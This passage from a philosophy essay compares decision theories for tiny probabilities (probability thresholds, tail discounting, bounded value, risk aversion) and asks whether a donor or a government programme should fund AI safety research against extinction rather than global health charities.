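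Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a better reason for ignoring some small probabilities. It separates low objective chances, such as the chance of 50 tails in a row, from low degrees of belief that come from uncertainty about what the world is like. It considers rounding down only the second kind. This would count against futures in which people fill the galaxy with digital minds, since nobody knows whether such minds are possible. It counts less clearly against the gift. The donor may be quite confident that safety research helps, and her chance of making the difference is small mostly because $2.6 million is a small part of the money needed.

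### How finely to divide the outcomes

We can't use a threshold until we know what to apply it to because, like Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold, it gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the risk. At a constant rate, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 19,500 a year, which is below Buffon's threshold, and Kosonen points out that even a high risk would look tiny if measured by the hour. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every theory that ignores unlikely possibilities depends on how we divide them up.

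Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting that avoids this problem. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change its place in the ranking.

Under tail discounting, the donor's tiny chance of preventing extinction still counts. Suppose she ignores the worst 0.01% of outcomes and the best 0.01%. Even if nothing is worse than extinction, most of its 0.38% probability lies outside the part she ignores. Her gift moves 1 in 100 million of probability from extinction to survival, and that shift counts in full. She does have to ignore the very best futures if their combined probability is below 0.01%. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, concludes that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. For tail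 discounting this looks right, provided the more ordinary futures contain enough people.

Tail discounting has serious faults of its own. If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives falls just below the threshold, the theory treats it as no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life. Kosonen adds that a trader could get someone who follows the theory to pay for something they could have kept for free.

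### One donor or everyone together

Other versions of the theory ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. For the donor there are three states: AI kills everyone whether or not she gives, AI kills nobody whether or not she gives, or her gift determines whether AI kills everyone. The last state has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold she should ignore it and give to the charities.

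Kosonen thinks this is the strongest objection to longtermism that she considers. She answers it in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about her research, with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would probably succeed. If firing has some small downside and each operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth.

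The same problem arises for the programme if 10,000 donors each apply Condorcet's threshold to their own gifts. None of them gives, although the chance that their combined gifts would prevent extinction is well above the threshold. A government can make the same mistake by splitting its $26 billion into 10,000 grants and asking whether each is likely to prevent extinction. Kosonen argues that anyone who ignores unlikely states must either account for what the group can do, in which case the objection to longtermism fails, or accept that following the theory leads to terrible decisions about asteroids.

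This is a strong argument against judging each gift alone, but it doesn't show which group a donor should count herself in. About 700 donors like her would together reach Condorcet's threshold, and 10,000 would reach Buffon's. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests applying the threshold to a whole policy, such as always wearing a seat belt, rather than to each journey. That works well for a driver, who controls her own future journeys, but a donor doesn't control what anyone else gives. She can reasonably see her gift as a share of a common project if thousands of others are already giving, but if hardly anyone else gives, the group's chance is not much better than hers.

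AI also differs from the asteroid in Kosonen's example, where the group will probably succeed. If the risk is 0.38%, all 10,000 donors acting together have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, so someone with a threshold slightly above Buffon's could consistently refuse to join them.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to count every probability, however small, but hold that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. On this view, each extra happy life adds less value as the number of lives grows, and the total approaches that limit.

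Under this theory, the programme and the gift get the same verdict. Both match the charities if the ceiling allows preventing extinction to be worth at least as much as saving about 53 billion lives, and otherwise neither does. With a ceiling equal to 100 billion lives, the donor can fund AI safety whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10⁴⁵.

A ceiling on value leads to strange choices elsewhere. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if you accept one more second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years already takes you almost to the ceiling, you should refuse. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people depend on how much good already exists. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that its happy past is a fabrication. Its citizens can choose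 a project that will almost certainly help everyone, or one that will help a few people only if the past was in fact terrible. They might have to prefer the second, because if the past was good, it has already brought them so close to the ceiling that further improvements barely count.

Someone who thinks that value probably has a ceiling may still end up reckless. Suppose she is 99% sure that it has one and 1% sure that it doesn't. A popular approach to moral uncertainty is to treat moral theories like uncertain facts and maximise expected utility. If she does this and also accepts any judgement that all her theories share, her overall scale of value must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If one of those scales has no limit, neither does the sum, and she ends up reckless. Beckstead and Thomas think this could be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

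### Disliking risk, and disliking making no difference

Many people would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows for this preference by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. One simple version squares the probability of getting each outcome or a better one, so a 50% chance of a gain counts as only 25%.

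The implications for AI safety depend on what the person is risk-averse about. She might want the world as a whole to avoid bad outcomes. In that case, if extinction is the worst possible outcome, the gift works like insurance. It raises the chance of survival from 99.62% by 1 in 100 million, and the square of that chance by almost 2 in 100 million, so she values the gift nearly twice as much as someone who maximises expected value.

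Her conclusion can reverse if the future might be worse than extinction. Suppose survival brings a 70% chance of a good future and a 30% chance of a future as bad as the other is good. Expected value favours survival, but squaring the 70% gives the good future a weight of 49% and leaves 51% for the bad one, so extinction is preferable. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that theories of this kind do not support longtermist projects and sometimes recommend hastening extinction. He doesn't decide whether we should accept that conclusion or reject the longtermist values that lead to it.

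A donor might instead dislike the thought that her own money will achieve nothing, and so apply the squaring rule to the difference she makes. The rule gives a 1 in 100 million chance a weight of 1 in 10 quadrillion, so her gift matches saving 530 lives for certain only if preventing extinction would save about 5 quintillion people. For the programme, the figure is about 530 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives is below both figures.

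This attitude is understandable, but it makes the answer depend on whether donations are counted separately or together. If the 10,000 donors treat their money as a single programme, the future needs to be only a ten-thousandth as large to justify their giving, even though nothing about AI or the future has changed. Squaring also doesn't rule out fanaticism, since a large enough payoff can outweigh even a squared probability.

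In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the highest expected value if they considered a long series of decisions together. Over many separate gambles, the gains and losses tend to even out. But if each gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of success, it would take about 100 million gifts to expect one success, and gifts that all aim to prevent the same catastrophe can't produce more than one. Zhao's argument therefore supports the donor less than it would support someone funding many small health projects.

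### Which theories support the programme and the gift?

The table assumes that 770 billion people would follow if humanity survived, and that the money could otherwise save lives at $5,000 each.

| Theory | Fund the programme? | Fund the gift? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore a chance of making a difference below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Borderline | No |
| The same, below 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Yes | No |
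| The same, below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet's threshold, applied to 10,000 donors together | Yes | Yes |
| Tail discounting, ignoring the best and worst 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling on value equal to 100 billion lives | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling on value equal to 30 billion lives | No | No |
| Risk aversion about the world, if extinction is the worst outcome | Yes | Yes |
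| Risk aversion about one's own difference | No | No |

The results could change if the long future is unlikely. In the earlier case, births probably dwindle, leaving 25 billion people to come, but there is a 3% chance of 770 billion. The programme then just beats the charities, at a cost of about $4,750 a life. However, the chance that it both prevents extinction and secures the larger future is 3 in a million, which is below Condorcet's threshold.

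Someone who uses that threshold has to decide which probability to test. If she tests only the chance that the programme prevents extinction, 1 in 10,000 is high enough, and she can then value survival in the ordinary way, including the 3% chance of a long future. If she tests the combined chance that the programme prevents extinction and a long future follows, she has to ignore the long future. The cost then rises to about $8,000 a life, and the charities save lives for less. Testing the combined probability seems hard to justify here, because a 3% chance of a long future is not tiny, and splitting survival into more and more detailed futures could make every one of them too unlikely to count.

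Futures in which people settle the galaxy are much easier to dismiss. If they have a 1 in 20,000 chance, tail discounting removes them. It keeps the donor's 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, because it ignores extreme outcomes rather than small influence. A ceiling of 100 billion lives makes the size of these futures almost irrelevant. Monton's threshold would keep them but exclude the chain of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that troubled Tarsney. None of these exclusions affects the case for the programme or the gift if about 45 billion future people are likely enough to exist even if nobody settles space.
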